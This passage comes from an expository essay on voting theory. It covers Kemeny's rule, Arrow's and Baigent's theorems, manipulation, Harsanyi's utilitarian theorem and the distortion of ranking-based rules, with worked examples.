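These guarantees apply only to the total distance, so they don't guarantee the right winner. In the example with four abc voters, two bac voters and three cba voters, bac has a total distance of 10 and abc has 11. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 10% of the minimum could return either ranking, so either b or a could win. That may not matter much for merging search results, but in a close election voters would want the exact answer.

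## Which of Arrow's conditions does distance minimisation give up?

Kemeny's rule outputs a ranking, so one can test it directly against Arrow's conditions, which concern rules that give a single result for every profile. Under Kemeny's rule, several rankings sometimes tie for closest. Suppose the group breaks such ties alphabetically, choosing abc over bca, for example.

This tie-break favours options whose names come early in the alphabet, but some favouritism is hard to avoid. If nine voters split evenly between abc, bca and cab, the three options are equally supported, but a strict ranking must still put one of them first. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) shows that a rule that returns a single strict ranking can treat all voters alike and all options alike only if every prime factor of the number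 of voters is larger than the number of options. With three options, that allows 5, 7 or 25 voters, but not 9 or any even number.

Kemeny's rule easily meets three of Arrow's five conditions. It works for every profile, because there are finitely many rankings and one of them must be closest. The result is transitive because the rule chooses only among rankings. With three or more voters there is no dictator, because if all voters but one submit the same ranking, that ranking is the result.

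Distance minimisation satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose every voter ranks x above y, but some group ranking has y above x. If we swap x and y, every voter agrees with the new order of that pair. The only other pairs that change involve an option z between them. The old ranking had y above z, and the new one has x above z. Anyone who disagrees with the new order ranks z above x, and therefore also above y, so they disagreed with the old order too. The same reasoning covers the change from z above x to z above y. The swap therefore reduces the total distance, so the original ranking wasn't the closest.

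By Arrow's theorem, Kemeny's rule must then violate independence. In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters) it outputs abc, which ranks a above c. If b drops out, c beats a by 5–4. The order of a and c can also reverse with b still on the ballot. If two of the abc voters change to bac, b beats both rivals and the group ranking becomes bca, which puts c above a even though no voter has changed how they rank those two.

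Any rule that selects the closest shared ranking, whether by swap distance or another measure, works for every profile and gives a transitive result. If it also meets the Pareto condition and has no dictator, it must therefore violate independence.

### How much independence is left?

Kemeny's rule keeps a weaker condition, which H. Peyton Young called local independence. If some options occupy consecutive places in the group ranking, they stay in the same order when all the other options drop out. The previous section's argument for dropping only the top or bottom option also applies here, because rearranging a block of consecutive options within their places doesn't change the order of any pair that includes an option outside the block.

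In Profile 2, a and b are neighbours in the group ranking, and so are b and c. If c drops out, a still ranks above b, and if a drops out, b still ranks above c. The order of a and c reverses only if b, which is between them, drops out.

Suppose abc is a department's ranking of candidates for a job. If a declines the offer, the department can turn to b, and then to c, without voting again. If b instead takes another job before any offer is made, a is still first on the list, although five of the nine members prefer c to a. Arrow's example of the candidate who dies after the vote therefore counts against Kemeny's rule only when that candidate was ranked neither first nor last.

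Local independence also gives some protection against spoilers. An option that finishes last can't have changed the order of the others, so nominating c in Profile 1 can't help b, although it can under Borda's rule. But local independence doesn't stop the near-copies in the previous section from helping B against A. After enough copies of C have joined, the group ranks B first, then C and its copies, then A, and the condition offers no protection against options in the middle.

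When the majorities form no cycle and no pair ties, Kemeny's ranking follows all of them, and removing any of the options doesn't change the order of the rest. Kemeny's rule therefore violates independence only when there are cycles or ties, where a ranking can't satisfy every majority anyway. Borda's rule violates independence even in Profile 1, which has neither. For a group that rarely has cycles, local independence seems to preserve most of what made Arrow's condition attractive. It is less reassuring where somebody can create a cycle by adding options.

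### Do small changes of opinion have small effects?

Independence limits which changes of opinion can affect a result. With a distance between rankings, one can also limit how much they affect it. One such condition is that if profile Q is closer to profile P than R is, measured by the sum of the voters' changes, then the result for Q must be at least as close to the result for P as the result for R is. Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that no rule can meet this condition, treat all voters alike and respect unanimity (return any ranking that all voters share).

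An example with two voters shows why. Suppose Ann's ballot is abc and Bob's is bac, which differ by one swap. If they trade ballots, each ballot changes by one swap, so the new profile is at distance 2 from the original. The result stays the same, because the rule treats Ann and Bob alike. If only Bob changes his ballot, to abc, the new profile is at distance 1 from the original. Since the larger change didn't affect the result, this smaller one must not affect it either. Both ballots are now abc, so the result is abc, and it must have been abc before Bob changed his ballot. But if Ann had changed hers to bac instead, the same argument would show that the original result was bac, which is a contradiction.

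In a larger electorate, all the voters start at abc and change to bac one at a time. Whenever both ballots are present, two voters exchanging ballots would change the profile by a distance of 2 without affecting the result. One voter's change is a distance of only 1, so it can't affect the result either. The result is therefore the same when everyone votes bac as when everyone votes abc, which contradicts unanimity.

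Baigent's theorem also holds under weaker assumptions. Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, replace respect for unanimity with the weakest possible requirement that the result not be imposed on the voters. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, points out an apparent gap in Baigent's proof for odd numbers of voters, and shows that with three or more voters the theorem doesn't require equal treatment of voters. It is enough that unanimous electorates can obtain every ranking.

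That rules out even dictatorship, which is a reason to doubt the condition. If a dictator swaps two options, the group ranking changes by one swap. If two other voters reverse their whole ballots, the group ranking doesn't change. The dictator's small change doesn't have too large an effect, since the result moves exactly as far as the ballot did. But Baigent's condition also forbids a large change from having a smaller effect than a small one, which goes well beyond requiring small changes to have small effects. Huang considers this too demanding.

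One could also object that Ann and Bob's trade shouldn't count as a change, since the same ballots are in the box. Eckert (2004), in *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, reformulates the condition so that such trades don't count, but finds that it still conflicts with a weak requirement about compensating for pivotal changes.

Huang suggests comparing profiles voter by voter, so that a change counts as smaller only if it is smaller for every voter. A dictatorship meets this version, but Kemeny's rule doesn't. Take three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab. If they pass their ballots round in a circle, each voter moves by two swaps and the result stays the same. If instead the first two voters each make one swap to reach bac, and the third keeps cab, every voter has moved less. But the group ranking changes to bac, because two of the three ballots are now bac.

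Perhaps the most natural version of the idea is that one swap on one ballot should move the group ranking by at most one swap. Kemeny's rule fails this too. In Profile 2, after one abc voter changes to bac, abc and bca tie with a total distance of 11, and the alphabetical tie-break keeps abc. When a second abc voter makes the same swap, the result becomes bca, and a falls from first place to last.

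Any other rule that ranks three options strictly, treats voters alike and meets the Pareto condition must also make such jumps. The six rankings abc, bac, bca, cba, cab and acb form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap. Suppose the group ranking never moves more than one step when a ballot moves one step, and one voter's ballot goes once round the ring while the others stay fixed. The group ranking ends where it started, so it has gone round some whole number of times, k. Moving another voter's ballot by one step shifts the group's path by at most one step at each point, which isn't enough to add or remove a full turn, so k doesn't depend on the other ballots. Because the rule treats voters alike, k is also the same for every voter.

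If n voters each go round once, the group ranking must therefore go round nk times. But if they go round together, the Pareto condition makes the group ranking follow them, so it goes round exactly once. With two or more voters, nk can't equal 1. Baigent's theorem was modelled on a related one for continuous preferences, which Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1982.

Shmuel Nitzan replied to Baigent in *More on the Preservation of Preference Proximity and Anonymous Social Choice* (1989) that a rule can preserve proximity near unanimous profiles. For example, if more than half of the voters have the same ranking, Kemeny's rule always selects it, because it agrees with the majority on every pair. If nine voters start with identical ballots, any four of them can therefore switch to any other rankings without changing the group ranking.

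So a small change in the ballots has little effect on the group ranking when voters largely agree, but it can have a large effect when two quite different rankings are almost equally close to the ballots. This is uncomfortable but not unique to distance methods, since one vote can also change the winner of a two-candidate election.

### Lying about one's ranking

With ties broken, Kemeny's rule always picks one winner, any option can win, and nobody is a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies to the winner, and some voter can sometimes gain by lying. The same goes for Borda's and Dodgson's rules. Here is an example for Kemeny's rule with five voters:

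| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | abc |
| 1 | acb |
| 2 | bac |
| 1 | cba |

Option b beats a and c by 3–2 each, and a beats c by 4–1, so the group ranking is bac. If the abc voter reports acb instead, c beats b by 3–2 and the majorities form a cycle. The rankings acb and bac now tie with a total distance of 6, and the alphabetical tie-break selects acb, so the voter who misreported gets their favourite, a.

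But the liar has gained nothing if we judge the result by its distance from their own ranking, because bac and acb are both one swap from abc. Athanasoglou and colleagues discuss the same two rankings in an example adapted from Nishimura and Ok. A professor ranks three job candidates ABC, and the department will hire the highest available candidate on its list. The list ACB gives the professor a better result than BAC if all three are available or only A and B are, and a worse one only if the choice is between B and C. The professor would probably prefer ACB, so swap distance is an imperfect measure of what people want from a ranking.

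Bossert and Storcken (1992) first studied strategic voting on the assumption that voters judge group rankings by swap distance. They proved that if a rule lets no group of voters gain by lying together, it can't both allow every ranking to be the result and satisfy a technical condition called extrema independence. Athanasoglou and colleagues call extrema independence "relatively esoteric", and requiring that no group can gain by lying is much stronger than requiring that no single voter can.

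A single voter can also manipulate Kemeny's rule once there are four options. Suppose three voters have the ballot abcd, two have bcda and two have cdab. The group ranking is abcd, with a total distance of 14 against 15 for bcda. If one cdab voter submits cdba instead, the totals become 15 and 14, and bcda wins. The voter's true ranking, cdab, is four swaps from abcd but only three from bcda, so lying gives the voter a closer group ranking, even though it puts their least favourite option, b, first.

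In 2014, Bossert and Sprumont obtained positive results by counting fewer lies as successful. On their definition, a lie succeeds only if the new group ranking is between the honest result and the liar's true ranking, meaning that it keeps the order of every pair on which those two agree. The cdab voter's lie doesn't count because the new ranking, bcda, puts b above a, while both the voter's true ranking and the honest result, abcd, put a above b.

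Kemeny's rule with a fixed tie-break passes this test. Suppose a lie could change the result from r to some r′ between r and the liar's true ranking. Then r′ is closer to the true ranking than r is, by exactly d(r, r′). Since r won with honest ballots, the other voters' total distance to r must be smaller than their total distance to r′ by at least d(r, r′). By the triangle inequality, a false ballot can be closer to r′ than to r by at most d(r, r′). So r′ can at most tie with r, and only if the two were already tied with the honest ballots. The fixed tie-break chose r then, so it will choose r again.

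This protection is weak, because most pairs of rankings aren't comparable in this way. Athanasoglou showed in 2016 that every rule Bossert and Sprumont had identified fails when voters judge results by swap distance, though some pass with only three options.

Apart from dictatorships and rules that ignore the ballots, the first known rules to pass for any number of options are the semi-dictator rules of Athanasoglou and colleagues. With two voters, the group ranking copies the first voter's ballot, except that the second voter decides the order at certain pairs of neighbouring places. These pairs must not be too close together. Suppose the second voter controls places 1–2 and 3–4, and the voters' true rankings are abcde and badce. If both vote honestly, the result is badce, which is two swaps from the first voter's ranking. If the first voter instead submits acbde, the result is acbde, which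 is only one swap away. If the second voter controls places 1–2 and 4–5 instead, the first voter cannot get a closer result by lying.

For two voters, these are the only rules that resist lying in this sense, meet the Pareto condition and treat all options alike, but they don't treat the voters alike. Rules that instead treat the voters alike but favour some options exist for three options, and a computer search found one for two voters and four options. A group that wants full protection against lying on the swap-distance standard therefore has to accept quite a lot of unfairness, and most groups would probably rather put up with some lying.

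### Better off at home

A voter can also influence the result by not voting. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more options and at least 25 voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter a better result for not voting. This no-show paradox affects both Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules, but not Borda's. Under Borda's rule, a ballot that ranks x above y gives x more points than y, so adding it can't turn a victory for x into one for y.

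Suppose eleven people can vote under Kemeny's rule:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abcd |
| 3 | bcda |
| 4 | cdab |

The total distance is 24 for bcda and 25 for abcd, so b wins, although the four cdab voters rank it last. If one of them stays at home, both totals are 21, and a wins by the alphabetical tie-break. If two stay at home, a wins outright, because the total is 17 for abcd and 18 for bcda. The absentees prefer a to b, so they do better by not voting.

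The paradox disappears if voters care about the whole ranking and judge it by swap distance. Adding a ballot can never move Kemeny's group ranking further from the person who casts it. Without that ballot, the old ranking had the smallest total distance or won a tie for it, so another ranking can replace it only by being closer to the new ballot. In the example, the fourth cdab voter changes the group ranking from abcd, which is four swaps from their own, to bcda, which is three swaps away but has their least favourite option at the top.

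## Is minimising total distance a form of utilitarianism?

Suppose voters really do judge a group ranking by how many swaps it is from their own. We can then write voter i's utility for a group ranking r as

uᵢ(r) = −d(r, vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the voter's ballot and d is the swap distance. Adding these up over all voters gives minus the total distance, so the ranking with the smallest total distance is also the one with the greatest total utility. In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), abc has a total utility of −10 and every other ranking has less. For voters like these, Kemeny's rule is utilitarian.

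Borda's rule works the same way if a voter's utility for an option is minus the number of options ranked above it, and so does plurality if voters care only whether their favourite wins. Dodgson's rule also minimises a sum, but the number of swaps one voter has to make depends on the other ballots, so the total doesn't split into a separate utility for each voter.

Kemeny's formula counts every swap as the same loss for every voter. Suppose everybody in Profile 2 cares four times as much about the order of a and c as about any other pair. The total loss from abc is then 3 + 2 + 20 = 25, while that from bca is 6 + 2 + 16 = 24, so bca becomes the best ranking. Or suppose that all pairs matter equally, but each swap is three times as great a loss for the two cab voters as for anyone else. Then the total loss is 14 from cab and 18 from abc. None of Kemeny's conditions for a distance concerns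 what voters gain or lose, so they give no reason to prefer equal losses to these unequal ones.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Utilitarians also need a reason to add up utilities. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on everyone, but never explained why they should sum them rather than combine them in some other way. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) offered an explanation that starts from choices under risk.

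A person's choices between lotteries can be used to measure how much they like things. Suppose someone prefers bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts, and we set the utility of a banana at 1 and that of a coconut at 0. If they are indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the utility of a strawberry is 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms, such numbers always exist, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities). The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

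Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries from worse to better for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries from worse to better overall obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher expected value of some weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights. (In 1955 Harsanyi used a weaker third premise, which only covered lotteries that are equally good for everyone. This leaves open the possibility of zero or negative weights.)

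*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is, say, 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.7. On the overall scale, let giving each of them a banana be worth 1 and giving each a coconut be worth 0. Let w be the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v the value of the reverse.

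If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, the overall value is 0.6w. The apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the third premise the two options are equally good overall. For the same reason, if Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry, the overall value is 0.7v.

In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, each of them has an even chance of the fruit they like, so the tosses are equally good for each and therefore equally good overall. Half the value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob must then equal half of 0.6w plus half of 0.7v, so the value of that outcome is 0.6w + 0.7v, a weighted sum of their utilities.

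*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if an overall ranking violates the third premise only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum.

But critics have questioned the premises. Suppose a single dose of medicine can save either Ann or Bob, and the two outcomes are equally good. Under the second premise, tossing a coin for the dose is no better than giving it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected to the third premise, arguing that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs don't. For example, two people may both welcome a gamble only because one of them is wrong about the odds.

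If one accepts the premises, there is a reason to add up voters' utilities. But these are utilities that people reveal in choices between lotteries, and a ballot doesn't contain them. If minus the swap distance were such a utility for a voter with the ballot abc, this voter would have to be indifferent between the group ranking acb for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of abc and a one-third chance of cba. Some voters might be, but it would be strange if all were.

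### Is it well-being that Harsanyi adds up?

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, and a utility that describes somebody's attitude to gambles may not measure how well off they are.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of well-being with one in which one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is the same in both, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the first outcome and 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the first. Ranking outcomes this way is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody worse off, and it is as compatible with Harsanyi's theorem as utilitarianism is.

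Harsanyi replied that Sen would be acting as a utilitarian while refusing to use the word, and called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. One can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length, surface area or volume. In her view, early utilitarians' talk of amounts of well-being was similarly vague, so there was no settled scale for Harsanyi to get wrong, and choices between lotteries are a reasonable way to settle one.

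Others have tried to answer Sen without appealing to vagueness. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utilities at once, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and ask what happens if that ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but doesn't think this saves Harsanyi's interpretation.

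Greaves's reply seems right but incomplete, because people have other ways to measure well-being. Health economists, for example, ask people how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. Suppose the answers place an illness at 0.5 on a scale from death (0) to full health (1), while people's choices between lotteries place it at 0.8. Even if we call the disagreement semantic, somebody dividing a health budget still has to decide which numbers to add up.

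The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Suppose it is better for anyone to have a moderate amount of well-being for certain than to gamble it on double or nothing. Then Harsanyi's sum, with the same utility scale for everyone, will also favour equality between people. Utilitarianism follows from the theorem only if the gamble is exactly as good as the certainty. John Broome, who has done much to defend Harsanyi, admits that this assumption looks implausible at first.

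### Comparing one voter with another

The weights w and v are a separate problem. Since the unit of Ann's scale is arbitrary, we can multiply her utilities by 100 and divide her weight by 100 without changing the sum. Greaves therefore accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people's well-being might count for more than others'.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by also assuming impartiality, which means that an outcome stays equally good if Ann and Bob trade levels of well-being. Applying this assumption requires being able to tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights in another way, for groups whose members have sufficiently diverse preferences.

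Harsanyi thought a rational, impartial person has to act as if they had compared people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so properly. In the same way, somebody who bets on a horse race has to act as if they had assigned probabilities to the horses. Harsanyi also proposed a thought experiment in which one chooses between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the society with the highest average utility, though John Rawls argued that one should instead choose the society whose worst-off position is best.

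Kemeny's rule compares voters by giving them all the same scale. With three options, everybody's utility runs from 0 for their own ranking to −3 for its reverse, whether they barely care about the result or stand to lose their livelihood. This may be a fair way to run an election, for the same reason that giving each person one vote is fair, but its fairness gives us no reason to think that the total distance measures how well off the voters will be.

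### Same ballots, different best options

Even if we could put all the voters on a common scale, their rankings wouldn't be enough. In Profile 1, for instance, the best option depends on how much the three abc voters like b:

| | Three abc voters | Two bca voters | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | a 1, b 0.9, c 0 | b 1, c 0.1, a 0 | 3 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Case 2 | a 1, b 0.1, c 0 | b 1, c 0.1, a 0 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

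A rule that uses only rankings can't be right in both cases. Kemeny's rule elects a, which is wrong in case 1, and Borda's rule elects b, which is wrong in case 2.

Borda's rule always picks the option with the highest total utility if every voter's utilities are evenly spaced over the same range. If every voter values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, the totals in Profile 1 are 3, 3.5 and 1, which are half the Borda scores. With these utilities, a voter would be indifferent between getting their second choice for certain and a coin toss between their first and third.

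This assumption has some justification if the ballots are all we have. Suppose each voter's utilities for the three options are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the highest of the three is 0.75, the middle 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. These averages are evenly spaced, so Borda's rule elects the option with the highest expected total utility. In Profile 1 that option is b, with an expected total of 3, compared with 2.75 for a.

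But options on a real ballot aren't independent random draws. Every voter in Profile 1 ranks c directly below b, as they would if c were a near-copy of b. Suppose the abc voters value b at 0.05 and c at 0, while the bca voters value b at 1 and c at 0.95. Then a's total is 3 and b's is only 2.15. Borda's rule goes wrong here because it counts c as a full step below b, even though voters value the two almost equally.

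### Measuring the loss

In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of how much welfare a rule can lose by using only rankings. They divided the total welfare of the best option by the total welfare of the option the rule elects. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can have across all ballots and all utilities that fit them. In case 1, electing a gives a ratio of 4.7/3, or about 1.57. In case 2, electing b gives 3/2.3, or about 1.3.

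Without further assumptions, the ratio has no upper limit. If one voter prefers a and another prefers b, the loser may have a million times more at stake than the winner. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) points out that no deterministic rule has a finite distortion in this setting. With many voters, no randomised rule does better than ignoring the ballots and drawing an option at random.

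Researchers therefore usually put all voters on a similar scale. Under the unit-sum assumption, each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The distortion of the best deterministic rule then grows in proportion to m², where m is the number of options. Plurality achieves this growth rate. With n voters, at least n/m rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total welfare is at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

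With ten options, this guarantees only that the winner provides at least a hundredth of the best possible welfare. Such a large loss is unlikely, because it requires the winner's supporters to be almost indifferent among all ten options while nearly everyone else cares intensely about the same rival. With randomised rules, the worst-case loss grows only as the square root of m.

A common alternative is the unit-range assumption, under which each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1, as in the two cases above. For Profile 1, the choice between these assumptions determines which option is safer:

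| Assumption | Worst ratio if a wins | Worst ratio if b wins | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-range | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 3/2 = 1.5 | b |
| Unit-sum | 3 | 5.5 | a |

Under unit-range, the worst case for electing a is that the abc voters like b as much as a, so b's total is 5 and a's is 3. The worst case for electing b is that the abc voters don't value b at all, so a's total is 3 and b's is 2. Under unit-sum, a voter may also value all three options equally, at a third each. If the two bca voters are indifferent in this way and the abc voters care only about a, then a's total is 3.67 and b's is 0.67. If the abc voters are indifferent instead and the bca voters care only about b, then b's total is 3 and a's is 1.

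So the dispute over Profile 1 becomes a question about the scales of voters' utilities, which can't be determined from the ballots. The unit-sum assumption also makes a voter's scale depend on the list of options. Ge and colleagues note that adding a copy of an option changes which utilities fit the ballots. They instead treat an option's utility as a weighted sum of its features, which avoids this problem and gives bounds that depend on the number of features. Their work is partly about AI training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning from comparisons can lose welfare in a similar way in that setting.

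Another response is to ask voters for more than a ranking. According to *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026), asking each voter for their exact utility for a few options can sharply reduce distortion. With two such questions per voter, distortion grows only with the square root of the number of options or the number of voters, whichever is smaller. But voters find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, which is the problem rankings were supposed to avoid.

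### Voters and options as points in space

Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues introduced a different version of distortion in 2015. In their version, voters and options are points in a space, such as homes and possible sites for a library. The distance from a voter to an option measures how bad the option is for that voter, and voters rank the nearest option first. The best option is the one with the smallest average distance from the voters. A voting rule uses only the ballots, without knowing the distances. Its metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the average distance to its winner to the average distance to the best option.

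Minimising total distance doesn't require normalising anyone's scale, because everyone's burden is measured as a distance in the same space. The method settles the problem of comparing people by assuming that equal distances are equal burdens, so a kilometre counts the same for a marathon runner as for somebody on crutches.

No deterministic rule can have a metric distortion below 3. Suppose half the voters prefer a, the other half prefer b, and the two options are 1 km apart. If the rule elects b, it may be that everyone who prefers a lives right next to a, while everyone who prefers b lives at the midpoint. (We can put them a few steps closer to b to avoid ties.) The average distance is then

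- to a: ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼ km
- to b: ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ km

so b is three times as far away as a. If the rule elects a instead, the mirror image of this map gives the same ratio.

A similar calculation limits how much worse than a rival an option can be if a share p of the voters prefer it. Let x be the option, y the rival and D the distance between them. The voters who prefer x are at least as close to x as to y. By the triangle inequality, the others are at most D further from x than from y. The average distance to x is therefore at most the average distance to y plus (1 − p)D. Everyone who prefers x is also at least D/2 from y, so the average distance to y is at least pD/2. Together, these bounds show that the average distance to x is at most 2/p − 1 times the average distance to y.

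If x has a majority over y, p is at least a half and the ratio is at most 3, so a Condorcet winner's total distance is at most three times that of the best option. In Profile 1, three fifths of the voters prefer a to b, so the ratio for a is at most 2.33. Two fifths prefer b to a, so the limit for b is 4. The ratio for b reaches 4 if the abc voters live at a, the bca voters live halfway between a and b, and c is at b. On this standard a is the safer choice, and Borda's rule, which elects b, can do worse than the best possible guarantee.

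It was hard to find a rule that guarantees 3 even when majorities form a cycle. Anshelevich and colleagues proved a bound of 5 for Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered the bound to about 4.24 in 2019 with a new rule, and in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that achieves 3.

Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule with the same guarantee, called plurality veto. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has points, and the last option with points left wins. In Profile 1, a starts with 3 points, b with 2 and c with none. The two bca voters take points from a, and the abc voters take points from b until it has none, so a wins whatever order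 they vote in.

Even if the winner's total distance is at most three times the minimum, its total utility can be less than a third of the maximum. Suppose a voter's utility is 1 minus their distance from the chosen option. If the average distance is 0.3 to the best option and 0.9 to the winner, choosing the winner lowers average utility from 0.7 to 0.1. If the distances are 0.01 and 0.03, the ratio is the same, but average utility falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

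### Choosing at random

In the example with two options, a coin toss does better than any deterministic rule. The expected distance is ½ km on either map, which is twice the best possible instead of three times. No other lottery does better on both maps, so a randomised rule can't guarantee a ratio below 2.

The simplest randomised rule is to draw one voter and elect their favourite. According to *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026), its distortion is 3 − 2/n for n voters, which is close to 3 in a large electorate. Moses Charikar and colleagues found the first rule with a guarantee clearly below 3, about 2.753, in 2024. They mixed a new rule with an older one called maximal lotteries, which is based on a game where two players each name an option and a randomly drawn voter decides which of the two wins. Each player chooses how likely they are to name each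 option, and the rule elects options with the probabilities at which neither player can do better by changing theirs. In Profile 2 these probabilities are 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c.

Two papers in 2026 independently lowered the upper bound to 2.5 by mixing maximal lotteries with a randomised form of plurality veto. Shah then reached 2.1441 by changing the game so that one player draws several options and the voter compares the best of them with the other player's choice. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) independently proved a bound of 2.1248 with a related rule, which builds on earlier research on electing committees. Very little further improvement is possible, because Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan showed in 2022 that no rule can do better than about 2.1126. The last two upper bounds come from recent preprints,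 and both Shah and Cai and colleagues credit language models with the main ideas of the proofs. Shah checked his proofs himself, and Cai and colleagues used a computer to verify part of theirs.

These rules need more information from the ballots than Borda's and Kemeny's rules use. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) notes that a rule that uses only the share of voters who prefer each option to each other option can't guarantee a distortion below 3, even with randomisation. Knowing how voters rank each set of three options is enough to bring this down to 7/3.

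However, an expected distance averages over the possible winners, and a group that holds one election gets only one of them. In Profile 2, the maximal lottery elects b one time in nine, although a beats b by 6–3. That may be acceptable to a family that chooses a restaurant every week, but it may not be to a town building one library.

### Two different distances

Metric distortion and distance rationalisation both use the word "distance" and rely on the triangle inequality, but they measure different things. In distance rationalisation, the distance is between two profiles. It measures how much the voters would have to change their rankings to reach a consensus, and anyone can calculate it from the ballots. In metric distortion, the distance is between a voter and an option. It measures how bad the option is for that voter, and the ballots show only which options are closer to the voter than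 others.

An option can therefore need few swaps but be far from the voters, or the reverse. In Profile 1, making b everyone's first choice takes three swaps and making a everyone's first choice takes four, yet the voters may live four times as far from b as from a. Moving a voter's second choice to the top takes one swap whether it is one kilometre further away than their first choice or fifty.

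## Does the closest consensus favour the majority?

Adding up distances can let a large group outweigh a small one completely. Suppose ten people rank five options, six as abcde and four in the reverse order, edcba. The two camps disagree on all ten pairs, and any group ranking agrees with exactly one camp on each pair. A group ranking that is d swaps from the majority's is therefore 10 − d swaps from the minority's.

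Kemeny's rule minimises the sum of the distances, 6d + 4(10 − d) = 40 + 2d. This is lowest when d is 0, so the rule returns abcde and the minority doesn't get its way on a single pair. Minimising the sum of the squared distances gives a different answer:

6d² + 4(10 − d)² = 10d² − 80d + 400 = 10(d − 4)² + 240

This is lowest when d is 4, so the group ranking agrees with the majority on six pairs and with the minority on four. If the group instead minimises the largest distance to any voter, d is 5 and the ranking agrees with each camp on five pairs.

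| Swaps from abcde | Swaps from edcba | Sum | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 48 | 240 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 600 | 10 |

When distances are squared, a voter's first swap adds 1 to the total and their tenth adds 19, so voters who are already far from the group ranking have more influence on it.

The same happens with numbers. Six zeros and four tens have a median of 0, a mean of 4 and a midpoint of 5. The median minimises the total distance to the numbers, the mean minimises the total squared distance, and the midpoint minimises the largest distance. Kemeny proposed both a "median" and a "mean" rule for rankings in 1959 (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024, *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*). The median rule became famous as Kemeny's rule, and hardly anybody studied the mean rule.

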